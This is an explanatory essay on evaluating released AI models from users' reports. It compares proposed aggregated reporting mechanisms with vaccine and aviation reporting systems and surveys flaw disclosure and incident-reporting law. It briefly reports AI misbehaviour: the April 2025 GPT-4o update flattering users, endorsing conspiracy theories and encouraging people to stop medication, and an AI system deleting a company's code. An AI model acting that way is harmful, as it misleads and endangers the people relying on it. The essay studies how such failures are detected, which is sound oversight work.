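# Evaluating released AI models from users' reports

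## What changes once a model is released, and what users can tell us

Post-deployment evaluation studies how an AI system behaves after its developer has released it and people outside the company use it for their own purposes. These users are one source of evidence, because they encounter wrong answers, odd behaviour and sometimes harm, and some of them report it. Medicine and aviation have collected such reports for decades, but the practice is new for AI. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) knew of no public mechanism in mainstream use for collecting and combining reports about an AI system, and they propose a standing one in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

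On release day, most of the evidence about a model comes from tests. A static benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, given to every model in the same form and scored in the same way. For example, a tester might give each model the same few hundred high-school exam questions, compare its answers with a key and publish the percentage correct. Because only the model varies, one model's score of 80% can be compared directly with another's 70%.

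Pre-deployment testing covers all evaluation before release: benchmarks, trials with selected users, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. For example, a company about to release a health assistant might pay twenty pharmacists to spend a week trying to get unsafe dosing advice from it, using vague questions, misspelt drug names and invented patients who forget to mention their kidney disease. The pharmacists would find faults that no exam question would reveal. But they would still be only twenty people, chosen by the company, testing one version of the product for a week.

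After release, people use a model under new conditions, and sometimes in ways that nobody at the company thought of. In *Safe beyond sale*, an essay for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Stein and Dunlop (2024) argue that developers cannot reliably anticipate many of the harms, such as those that arise when two AI systems interact. They add that performance may shift when someone connects the model to a tool such as a web browser or a calculator. For example, the health assistant might give the right dose from its training when tested without a browser, but repeat a wrong one from an outdated web page when it has one.

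Conversations also get longer. An exam item is one question and one answer, but a user may go on for hours, and the model takes the earlier exchange as input for each new reply. An assistant could answer a dosing question correctly at the start and wrongly after fifty messages in which the user has insisted on a mistaken body weight. With memory, a feature that carries details from one conversation into later ones, two people who type the same question may also give the model different inputs.

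A model can also change after its release. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with little notice. Users complained online that the new version flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. By April 29, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai and colleagues point out that OpenAI had not foreseen the problem. The company noticed it because enough people had posted about the same thing, not through a formal reporting system.

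### Four kinds of evidence

Once a model is in use, evidence about it comes from reports, records of incidents and flaws, usage logs and preference votes. Each source gives a quite different view of the same failure, such as an assistant telling a parent to give a child ten millilitres of a medicine when the correct dose is five.

A report is an account that a person chooses to submit of a specific experience with an AI system. The parent who was corrected by a pharmacist, for example, writes down the question, the answer and what was wrong with it. One such account is an anecdote, but together with forty similar ones about liquid medicines, it begins to show a pattern in the system's errors. Dai and colleagues give a similar example from hospitals, where AI scribes write up doctors' consultations. Clinicians' reports might reveal that a scribe tends to make mistakes when patients must take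 a medication on a schedule. The hospital could then tell the manufacturer and warn its own staff in the meantime.

Incident databases catalogue separate harmful events involving many AI systems, and they draw largely on the news. The wrong dose would probably enter one only if the child ended up in hospital and a newspaper covered it. Even then, the entry might contain little information about the model. For example, one entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, concerns the New Orleans police using banned facial-recognition software, and it is more about the police's conduct than any particular error in the software. Flaw disclosure is narrower. A skilled outsider finds a specific defect, such as the assistant confusing milligrams with millilitres for one drug, and reports it to the developer. The developer fixes it and closes the case, usually without looking for patterns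 across many such cases.

Usage logs are the developer's records of conversations and ratings for all users, whether or not they complain. They include the parent's conversation and those of parents who never noticed the mistake. These conversations are hard to find because a wrong dose looks much like a right one until somebody checks. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how its Claude models are used, sorts a batch of conversations into clusters of similar ones and has Claude label each cluster. A cluster of questions about children's medicine would show that people commonly use Claude for this, but the cluster alone would not show whether any of the answers were wrong.

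A preference vote is a user's choice between two models' answers to the same prompt. The website LMArena collects such votes and ranks models by them. If one answer gives a dose of five millilitres and the other ten, a voter who does not know the correct dose may well pick whichever is better written. The vote records only a win for one model and a loss for the other, not the doses they gave.

### What a count of complaints leaves out

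Suppose 300 people complain about a wrong dose from the same assistant. If 10,000 people used it, 3% of users have complained, and the company has an emergency. If 100 million people used it, three users in a million have complained. Calculating the rate requires the total number of users, which can't be learned from complaints, however many there are. Outsiders may struggle to find that number elsewhere. Stein and Dunlop wrote in 2024 that information on who uses which model was available only through broad surveys and data on online activity, partly because companies cited competition and privacy.

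Even a known denominator leaves two quantities open. In its simplest form the count breaks down like this:

complaints = (users × share harmed × share of the harmed who complain) + mistaken complaints

Suppose a pharmacist reviews the 300 complaints and finds 60 in which the assistant was right and the user had misread the label, leaving 240. If every harmed user of the small product complained, 240 of its 10,000 users were harmed, or 2.4%. If only one in 10,000 harmed users of the large product complained, the 240 complaints represent 2.4 million people, also 2.4% of its 100 million users. The two products may therefore be equally dangerous, even though their complaint rates differ by a factor of ten thousand. If one in ten harmed users of the large product complained, the total falls to 2,400 people, or 24 in a million.

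An office can find some of the mistaken complaints by checking them. People who were harmed but didn't complain are harder to count, because there is no report to check.

### Two older systems

Dai and colleagues name two American reporting systems among their models, and both have lived with this arithmetic for a long time.

The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), collects reports of health problems that follow vaccination. Anyone can file a report without showing that the vaccine caused the problem, and the law requires health professionals and manufacturers to report certain events. According to CDC's *About the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, the system records the type of vaccine, the date of vaccination, when the problem began, the person's illnesses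 and medicines, and demographic details. When a report describes a death, a hospital stay, a permanent disability or another outcome that federal law classes as serious, staff try to get more information from the clinicians involved.

Analysts then look for what CDC calls a signal, which is an unusual pattern of reports or an unusually high number of them for one vaccine. A signal may lead to studies in other programmes, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses the medical records of large health-care organisations. These studies are necessary because coincidence alone produces reports. VAERS's guide to interpreting its data gives infants as an example. American babies receive millions of vaccinations a year, mostly between two and six months of age, when the risk of high fevers, seizures and sudden infant death is also greatest. Some will fall ill shortly after a vaccination that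 did not cause the illness. To tell whether there are more cases than chance would produce, an analyst needs the background rate of the illness in the general population, which the public VAERS database does not include, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes. The database usually lacks the number of people vaccinated as well. The COVID-19 vaccines, whose reports included cases of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), were an exception because CDC received reliable counts of doses.

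Underreporting is also uneven. Millions of injections cause sore arms that hardly anyone reports, while people probably report serious and unexpected events more often, according to VAERS. Media attention increases the number of reports. A May 2025 decision to include follow-up reports in the public files also added entries to the database, but no new adverse events.

Reports can still be useful. The physician Jake Scott recounts the best-known success in *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, an opinion article published by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. In July 1999 CDC described 15 infants, all reported to VAERS, who had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the intestine slides into another, after receiving RotaShield, the first licensed rotavirus vaccine. CDC judged that the evidence suggested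 a causal link without establishing one, and recommended postponing further doses. The reports justified that pause and further investigation. Studies comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated infants then confirmed the risk, and the vaccine left the market.

Scott wrote the article to oppose a plan that would change who reports. On October 8, 2026, the US health department announced measures on vaccine injury (HHS, 2026). By Scott's account, they include a proposal to pay physicians for reporting suspected cases and a way to file from a phone. According to KSL's *RFK Jr. tasks researchers with studying vaccine injuries*, the department expects payment to "encourage" reports. Scott welcomes easier filing, but he objects that payment will raise the number of recorded injuries whether or not actual injuries rise. He is right about the arithmetic, since the count rises when a larger share of affected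 people report, even if the vaccine hasn't changed. A more complete record could still be useful if people investigate the reports and don't compare the new totals directly with the old ones.

In October 1974, United Airlines had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but the account of it stayed inside the company. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), founded in April 1976, to that episode and the reviews after it. Its reporters are mostly professionals, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers and mechanics. They report near misses and hazards as well as things that went wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it as what it calls an independent third party, so that a pilot who admits an error is not writing to the body that can take away the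 licence.

Reporters also get some protection from penalties. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate, provided that no crime or accident was involved and the FAA has found no violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Federal regulation separately bars the FAA from using the reports in enforcement, except when they concern accidents or crimes (NASA, 2016).

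Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event, choose those that deserve full analysis, and sometimes call the reporter to clarify a detail. Then they remove names and other identifying details, return the identifying part of the form to its sender, and destroy the original. This protects the reporter, but NASA cannot verify the account once the identity is gone.

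Counts of reports to NASA need as much care as counts of vaccine reports. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but that doesn't mean flying became 22 times as dangerous. Intake fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. In a caveat attached to its data in 2008, NASA gave the example of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft leaves its assigned height. Several thousand of these were reported each year. They might have been over half of all altitude deviations, but the total was unknown, and people who volunteer reports are not a random sample.

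The system is good at bringing hazards to the attention of people who can investigate them. Analysts can send an alert when a report describes a hazard, and by the end of 2023 they had sent 7,436, about one for every 278 reports. Some replies from 2023 show the range of outcomes. Los Angeles airport found that its taxiway markings met the standard, but decided to repaint and enlarge one anyway because it could be hard to see in bad weather. An alert about a holding pattern uncovered a real discrepancy between two charts. After an alert about ramp procedures at Charlotte, the airport traced the trouble to a controller who had given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA has no direct authority to fix safety problems, so it depends on the airport or the FAA to act.

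## The case for collecting and aggregating reports from the public

The vaccine and aviation offices both collect individual accounts, look for patterns across them and pass what they find to people who can act. Dai and colleagues define a similar process for AI, which they call aggregated individual reporting (AIR). In a position paper first circulated in June 2025 and revised in June 2026, they argue that researchers, companies and policymakers should build mechanisms for it. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is titled *Mechanisms for Aggregated Individual Reporting Should be Established for Post-Deployment Evaluation*.

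Every AIR mechanism involves an evaluated system, an affected population and an administrator. The evaluated system is the model or product that the reports are about, such as ChatGPT or an algorithm that several banks use to decide on loans. The affected population is everyone who may report on the system, including people who never use it, such as loan applicants or the families of ChatGPT users. The administrator is the body that runs the mechanism. It is a first party if it operates the system, a second party if it is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, and a third party if it is an outsider, such as a government agency or charity.

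Members of the affected population submit reports about specific experiences. The administrator combines these over time into an evaluation, which should describe the system's behaviour in detail. Certain results of the evaluation lead the administrator to act. A complaints inbox where staff only answer each message has the reports but not the other elements. If an analyst also charts the messages each month, but no result would lead anyone to act, the inbox still does not meet the definition.

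### One mechanism, from form to action

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows what setting up such a mechanism would involve. It analyses comments that physicians in a large American hospital system left about an AI scribe called Abridge. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 physicians used Abridge in 50,123 consultations and left written comments on 467 of them. The researchers analysed the comments afterwards, and a system that detects problems as they arise is still their long-term goal. Jessica Dai is the lead author of both papers, so the hospital study illustrates the proposal but is not independent support for it.

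In this example the hospital is the administrator, but it cannot change the software. As administrator, Abridge would know more, such as which update went out on the day the complaints began, and could withdraw that update itself, but it could also keep an embarrassing result quiet. An outside charity would have little information beyond the reports, and would depend on the press or the courts to force a change.

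The hospital then has to decide who may report. In the study, only physicians reported. They see the draft soon after the visit, when they still remember what they said, but they can miss errors. A patient who goes home with a printed summary may notice that a drug the doctor stopped is still on the list. If the hospital lets patients report, it will also receive complaints about things the doctor said and the scribe recorded correctly.

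The form could be a blank box or a long list of fields. Suppose a physician tells a patient to taper a steroid, taking 40 milligrams a day for five days, then 20 for five days, then 10, but the draft note has only the first dose. If the physician types "taper wrong" into a box, the hospital learns that there is an error but not what it is. If the app also attached the draft and the physician's corrected version, an analyst could see which steps were missing. A field for severity would separate this error from a misspelt name, and a field for the patient's language would help an analyst check whether errors were more common in visits with an interpreter. But each field takes time to fill in, and 415 of the 470 physicians sent no comments, even though a few words would have been enough.

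Dai and colleagues list several ways to encourage reports, including a button that appears after each use, payment for reports that turn out to be right, and public summaries of what others have noticed. Any of these may also change which problems people report. For example, physicians who have just read a summary about tapers will probably examine tapers more closely.

Dai, Huang and colleagues combined the comments using software that clusters texts with similar meanings. Some of the first clusters concerned formatting or requests for new features, so the researchers set those 77 comments aside and clustered the other 390 again. The largest cluster, with 72 comments, was about medication, including misspelt drug names, wrong doses and tapering instructions too vague to follow. Another 67 comments were about sleep medicine, but that cluster seems to reflect one prolific sleep specialist.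 The most active physician overall sent 151 comments, nearly a third of the total. The clusters show that these errors happened, but not how often the scribe gets a dose wrong or whether it does worse in sleep medicine than in cardiology.

The hospital also needs a rule for when to act. If it acts after 50 comments on one subject, a single persistent physician, such as the sleep specialist, can trigger a response. Requiring eight different physicians to report faulty tapers within a month prevents this, but then a fault that only the three doctors in the sleep clinic encounter will never reach the threshold.

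Those who collect reports must also decide whether to watch for one harm or for any that emerges. A hospital that watches only for faulty tapers can use a statistical test with a known rate of false alarms, as Dai and several co-authors have proposed for discrimination in lending. If it wants to catch problems that nobody has thought of, it will probably need someone to judge the clusters of reports.

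Suppose eight physicians do report faulty tapers in March. A pharmacist draws 200 notes with tapering prescriptions at random and finds 14 with a wrong or missing step. This gives the hospital an estimated error rate of 7%, which it could not have calculated from the comments. The hospital sends the vendor examples without patients' names, tells physicians to check every taper by hand, and draws another 200 notes after the vendor's next update. It also tells the eight physicians what it did with their reports, so they have some reason to send more.

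### What users know that testers do not

The scribe's developer could have tested tapers before release if somebody there had thought of it. Dai and colleagues argue for asking the public partly on democratic grounds, but their main practical reason is that some failures are "unknown unknowns", which nobody at the company knows to look for. Users may come across these failures because they know their own work, language and circumstances. Much of the evidence comes from earlier research on systems such as image search and content moderation.

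*Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which Twitter users suspected that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They tried it on different pictures, posted the results and answered each other with counterexamples. Hong Shen and colleagues had named this kind of activity "everyday algorithm auditing" in 2021. According to Dai and colleagues, Shen's group found that users drew on lived experience, such as their cultural background, and on knowledge of the setting where they used a system. But the group studied cases that were already prominent on social media, so its work cannot show how many faults users miss, or how many they notice without getting others' attention.

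DeVos and colleagues studied how people find such faults. Late in 2020 they interviewed 23 people as they searched Google Images for harmful bias, then asked them to keep a 14-day diary of harmful behaviour by any algorithm. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, 74 about behaviour they had come across in everyday use and 86 about behaviour they had looked for.

Participants often noticed things the researchers had not anticipated. For example, many who looked at pictures of weddings remarked on the absence of disabled people. In a later workshop, a group discussed a report that a search for "person with disability" brought up mostly canes and wheelchairs. One participant, whose family included an autistic child, recalled searching online by symptoms and explained that results like these could mislead a family in that position.

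The study is limited evidence of what people report unprompted, because the researchers told participants what kind of thing to look for and paid them $5 for each diary entry, up to $30. Only 84 of the 160 reports contained any sign that an algorithm was responsible. No experts did the same task, so the study can't show that users find things experts would miss.

*End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) came closer to that comparison by choosing a system that experts had already audited: Perspective API, a widely used tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. Seventeen people without technical training examined it using IndieLabel, a program the researchers had built. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), each person first rated about 20 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". IndieLabel used these ratings to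 predict how that person would rate a much larger set, and displayed the comments where its predictions differed from Perspective's scores. In about half an hour, a participant could look through several topics and write a report for the developer.

The participants found some faults that experts had already found and others that had received little attention. Perspective missed some veiled hatred and flagged slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed. Participants also disagreed with one another. Some objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others thought it had no place in their community at all. This kind of audit shows where a system departs from a particular person's judgement, but the developer still has to decide whose judgement to follow. A report of a wrong dose is easier to resolve because a pharmacist can determine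 who is right.

Chatbot users also have a harder time noticing skewed results than people searching for images did. Google Images displays many results in a grid, and DeVos and colleagues observed that this made skewed results easier to recognise. A chatbot usually gives one answer, so someone who asks for a story about an engineer and gets a man cannot see whether the next hundred people also got a man.

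A user can judge whether an answer fits their own case. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) collected college students' reports on their conversations with ChatGPT. One student noticed that several section numbers in an answer came from an older edition of the text. A tester without the current edition would probably have accepted the answer.

### From single reports to a pattern

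Even observant users often cannot tell what they have found. In DeVos and colleagues' study, 10 of the 23 participants had trouble knowing whether bias was present. One workshop group discussed a report that YouTube kept recommending videos aimed at men to a user interested in game design. The group wanted to know the user's gender, search history and advertising settings. Twenty more reports from different people would have helped show whether these details mattered. If men, women and people with no search history had all received the same recommendations, the first user's gender and search history would have been very unlikely causes.

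Dai and colleagues argue that combining reports reveals which experiences belong together. In their example, individual doctors described cases of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination and remarked that the condition seemed common. They say analysts had to examine VAERS reports together before it became clear that the extra risk appeared to be limited to younger men. A doctor with three such patients could not have established that. However, one of the two studies they cite for this examined patients of a large health-care organisation, so reports were not the only way to discover the pattern.

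Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau passes each complaint to the financial company concerned, which must respond, but a company could answer every complaint without fixing the cause. If 500 customers complain about the same hidden fee, the bank can refund them and keep charging everybody else. Academics have found troubling trends by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came out of patterns in the database. A systematic search for such cases would provide stronger evidence.

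Complaints are also harder to dismiss in large numbers, since a company can treat one wrong answer as a fluke but not 500 similar ones. Dai and colleagues cite projects in which volunteers' data on YouTube recommendations and rideshare pay supported what users and drivers already suspected. They also think that likes and reposts on Twitter served as a rough count of complaints in the GPT-4o episode. Reddit threads about ChatGPT users who had developed spiritual delusions remained individual stories, and Dai and colleagues knew of no comparable response from OpenAI. But they acknowledge that a company can undo an update far more easily than it can fix a harm that builds up over weeks of conversation. OpenAI might therefore have responded differently even if users had complained about both problems in the same way.

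Some problems warrant action after a single report. Dai and colleagues accept that not every harm is statistical, but suggest that any high-level action on reports requires aggregation. The aviation system that inspired them is a partial counterexample, because its analysts can send an alert about a hazard that only one pilot has described. Similarly, if a scribe records a 5-milligram dose as 50, the hospital should act on the first physician's report. A sensible mechanism would send severe reports directly to someone who can check them and aggregate the rest.

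### Which existing systems qualify

The claim that AI has no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use depends partly on excluding incident databases, which Dai and colleagues leave out because they cover any AI system and mostly record news events. A monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, collects headlines worldwide, and the MIT AI Risk Repository adds tags to entries from the AI Incident Database. An analyst can count events by type and severity from this material, but can't learn which drugs a particular scribe gets wrong. Excluding these databases is therefore reasonable as they stand.

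The same goes for Clio, although it comes closer to the proposal because Anthropic built it to find unexpected uses of a single system. Its clusters don't show where users think Claude went wrong, whereas clusters of users' reports would.

Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find, are closer to AIR mechanisms. Dai and colleagues exclude them because companies usually resolve each flaw separately, though they mention a bounty scheme for bias as a rare exception. If a company that accepts reports from anyone began to look for patterns in them every month and act on what it found, it would have an AIR mechanism without changing its reporting form. Dai and colleagues expect AIR mechanisms to borrow much of the machinery of flaw disclosure.

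LMArena is the hardest to exclude. Members of the public vote on specific answers, and the site combines their votes over time. Dai and colleagues object that its main purpose is to rank models, and that a ranking is not detailed enough to guide action. But the site could publish the subjects on which each model loses most often, and a developer could promise to respond. Even then, people could not explain what went wrong through a vote, as they could in a report.

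The claim also covers only public or non-proprietary mechanisms. Chat products already have thumbs-down buttons and comment boxes. If a developer groups those comments every week and withdraws an update when one group grows, it has a first-party AIR mechanism, though outsiders might never hear of it.

Researchers have built tools that supply some of the missing public parts. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users compare the outputs of generative AI, discuss what they find and file a structured report. In August 2026, two months after the latest revision of the AIR proposal, Ojewale and colleagues published a browser extension for use alongside ChatGPT. Users describe the conversation, including its purpose and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5 and add a link that the researchers use to retrieve the full transcript.

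In a two-week pilot, 26 students sent 206 reports, of which 194 had usable transcripts. The average rating was 4.19, but the researchers counted 45 of the 194 conversations (23.1%) as failures, based on the students' own notes and ratings. One student gave a 4 to a conversation with 16 follow-up exchanges but noted that about 10% of the responses were inaccurate, which the rating alone would not have shown. The 23.1% is not ChatGPT's failure rate, because students chose which conversations to report.

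The pilot collected people's reports on a system and evaluated it, but it ended after two weeks and had no rule for acting on the results. Ojewale and colleagues have released the software so that other groups can run it, and adapting it to another chatbot only requires changing the rule that checks the links. They note that such a group would still need the standing to act on what it learns from the reports.

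## The case for reports from experts and from developers under legal duty

A student who rates a ChatGPT conversation cannot make OpenAI read the rating, and usually cannot show that the model would behave the same way again. Some researchers and legislators therefore want evidence from outsiders with the skill to document a defect, and from developers, whom the law can compel to disclose what went wrong.

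Outsiders and developers tend to report different things. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) distinguishes flaws from incidents. A flaw is a condition of the system, such as a tendency to confuse milligrams with millilitres. An incident is an event that harms somebody or could have done so. A researcher can find the flaw before anyone has taken a wrong dose, whereas a developer's legal duty to report usually starts with an incident.

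### Flaw reports that a developer can reproduce

In 2025 Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, and colleagues from Stanford and other institutions published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a proposal for such outsiders. According to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), people who find a flaw in an AI system usually either email the developer, and may never hear of it again, or post about it on social media. Longpre says neither route ensures the flaw is fixed.

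The proposal starts with a standard report form, with elements taken from software security that help a developer reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. Suppose a pharmacist notices that an assistant sometimes recommends ten times the right dose when a question contains "5.0 ml". If she writes only that the dose was wrong, an engineer may try the question once, get a correct answer and close the case. A better report would give the model version, the date, the exact wording of the question and the assistant's answers.

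She should also repeat the question, because a model can answer it differently each time. If 18 of 50 questions with "5.0 ml" produce the tenfold dose and none of 50 with "5 ml" does, the engineer knows where to look and can rerun all 100 to check a repair. The 36% failure rate for "5.0 ml" does not show how many users have received a wrong dose, because few of them may use that wording.

Reporters who use the form must avoid harming users, protect privacy and disclose responsibly. In exchange, Longpre's group wants companies to offer them a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue or ban someone who tests in good faith. Without one, the pharmacist could lose her account, because many AI companies restrict outside testing and an automated filter may flag a hundred questions about overdoses as misuse. Ruth Appel, another lead author, says safe harbours work well in cybersecurity.

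The last part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass reports between companies and keep a public list of known flaws and the developers' responses. Models trained on similar data or built in similar ways may share a flaw. If the pharmacist tells only OpenAI about the decimal point, Google and Anthropic may keep selling assistants that misread it. With a centre, all three would receive her 100 questions. Each would still have to run them to find out whether its own model has the flaw.

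Cybersecurity offers a precedent. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US defence research agency DARPA and Carnegie Mellon University created a coordination centre that has since helped handle thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice that developed around such work, in which researchers, vendors and officials fix a vulnerability together before they publish it. Whether to publish before a fix matters for AI too. Publishing the decimal error early would warn parents, but doing the same with a phrase that makes models give weapons instructions would help anyone who wanted those instructions.

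The comparison with software is weaker for repairs. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code, but retraining a model on corrected examples may fix the error with "5.0 ml" and not the one with "5.0 mg". When Stanford HAI described the proposal in April 2025, the group was still planning a prototype website and discussing a pilot of the centre, so the expectation of quick repairs was based on experience with ordinary software.

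### Adverse event reports

Outside researchers can test a model, but they can't see the company's records. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by Gailmard, Spence and Daniel Ho, argues that private companies hold most of the information about how released systems perform. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, which the three wrote with Christie Lawrence, proposes adverse event reporting systems as a remedy. It defines such a system as one that a government body runs or helps to run, and that collects specified information about harmful events and near misses in one place.

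A reporting system needs rules for who reports, what they report, in what form and how soon, who sees the reports, and what penalties or protections apply. For a health assistant, a law might require the developer to tell the FDA within three days about any hospital stay that followed the assistant's advice, and to include the conversation and the model version. The developer would pay a fine for concealing a case, and the FDA would send other developers the report with names removed.

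Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems. They recommend requiring reports at first only for narrowly defined, severe events, and placing that duty on the main developers. Users and companies that build on a model could report lesser harms voluntarily. They recommend starting narrow because a flood of trivial reports can hide the serious ones and discourage people from taking part.

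Much of the case for reports from experts and from developers under legal duty comes from medicine. In 1937 Elixir Sulfanilamide, a drug its maker had sold without safety testing, killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions. The FDA's programme for medical devices now requires reports from manufacturers, importers and hospitals, and accepts voluntary reports from patients and clinicians.

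In a medical project called RADAR, which began in 1998, academic researchers investigated individual cases and found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reports had missed. Some of their findings led to changes in drug labels. Gailmard and colleagues propose similar partnerships for AI because the agencies concerned have few technical staff.

Gailmard and colleagues draw on transport for examples of fast and candid reporting. Carmakers must send the US road safety regulator information on defects, injuries and deaths, and the regulator has required developers of automated driving systems to submit crash data within a day, which allows early recalls. Aviation shows the value of protecting people who admit mistakes. Gailmard and colleagues would extend similar protection to AI companies that report promptly, unless the companies were wilfully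 negligent.

That protection addresses a conflict that Wei and Heim found in their review of nine industries. Few reporting systems are good at both helping everyone learn from accidents and holding companies to account for them. A company that expects a fine for what it discloses has a reason to disclose little. But under a single system with strong protections, the regulator might learn a lot about a dangerous assistant and be unable to punish the company that sold it. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems, one for confidential reports from industry and another for citizens' reports that can lead to an audit.

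Gailmard and colleagues would also add AI to existing reporting systems where possible, so that a report about an AI medical device would go to the FDA's current programmes. This avoids duplicate forms, but the FDA's record with such devices is discouraging. *General framework governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined adverse event data on about 950 devices with AI functions, approved between 2010 and 2023, and judged the existing system insufficient for assessing their safety and effectiveness. A slight decline in how well a program reads scans after an update is harder to report than a stopped pump, because a clinician who sees one scan at a time may never notice it.

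### Databases built from the news

Without compulsory reports, outsiders have assembled records of AI incidents from public sources. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors filter them before publication. An entry describes the event, links to press coverage, and names the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those harmed. The OECD's monitor, launched in 2023, uses software to gather and classify headlines.

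A journalist who covers a child's overdose may have a screenshot of the chatbot's answer but probably not the model version, the earlier messages or the memory settings. Without those details, an engineer who reads the incident's database entry can't repeat the conversation and will struggle to tell a persistent fault from a rare one.

Adding entries does not solve this, because their number also depends on how many people use a model and how much it interests journalists. The entries also mix AI failures with misuse of AI. Wei and Heim's own list of recent harms includes both an AI system accidentally deleting a company's code and criminals using AI to commit a $25.6 million fraud.

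The databases are still useful for learning what kinds of harm occur. Wei and Heim call them good first steps, but find that they lack support from industry and government and that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. The American directory of dam incidents, by contrast, draws on federal programmes, engineers, professional bodies and private collections. Stein and Dunlop argued in 2024 that finding the root causes of AI incidents would require companies and public bodies to share detailed reports tied to specific outputs. Few would share such reports unless obliged to, and legislators have begun to create such obligations.

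### The law in December 2026

In July 2025, Wei and Heim counted only two jurisdictions that had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, China and the European Union. China's August 2023 rules require providers to set up a channel for users' complaints and to report illegal content to the government. California and New York have since passed their own laws. New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) gives the official text of New York's reporting duty, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares it with California's, and Jones Walker (2025), a law firm, summarises the European deadlines.

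| Rule | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | May the public report? | Must anyone aggregate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 2 to 15 days, depending on the type | Not under this article | Providers must analyse data on their own systems, under Article 72 |
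| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Nobody; it creates a right to complain | Any suspected breach of the Act | None | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Yes, through channels that developers publicise | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | A state office, yearly from January 2027 |
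| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes | A state office, yearly from January 2028 |

In the European Act, a provider is the company that puts a system on the market. High-risk systems include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into products such as medical devices. A dosing tool sold as a medical device could fall under Article 73, but a general chatbot does not become high-risk just because a parent asks it about medicine.

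Article 73 has little practical effect so far. According to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the law firm Abreu Advogados, an amending regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement does not mention Article 73, which is in a part of the Act that took effect in August 2026. But Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk systems, which can hardly operate until the rules defining those systems apply, so it appears to have no practical effect before the later dates.

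A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore keep using a hiring tool from 2026 without the tool's provider ever having to report an incident.

Providers will normally report to national authorities. If one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, it will usually report on any high-risk system to the European Commission's AI Office. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the Commission lists the aims of Article 73 as early detection of risks, accountability, quick action and public trust. These include both purposes that Wei and Heim consider hard to combine.

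Members of the public can instead use Article 85, which lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to the responsible authority. The authority must take the complaint into account. The amended Act allows the AI Office to respond to such a complaint by demanding documents, inspecting premises and ordering a company to provide access to its system, which is far more than an outside researcher can do. But the complaint has to concern a breach of the Act, and a wrong answer about medicine is not in itself a breach. Article 85 also does not require anyone to look for patterns across complaints about the same model.

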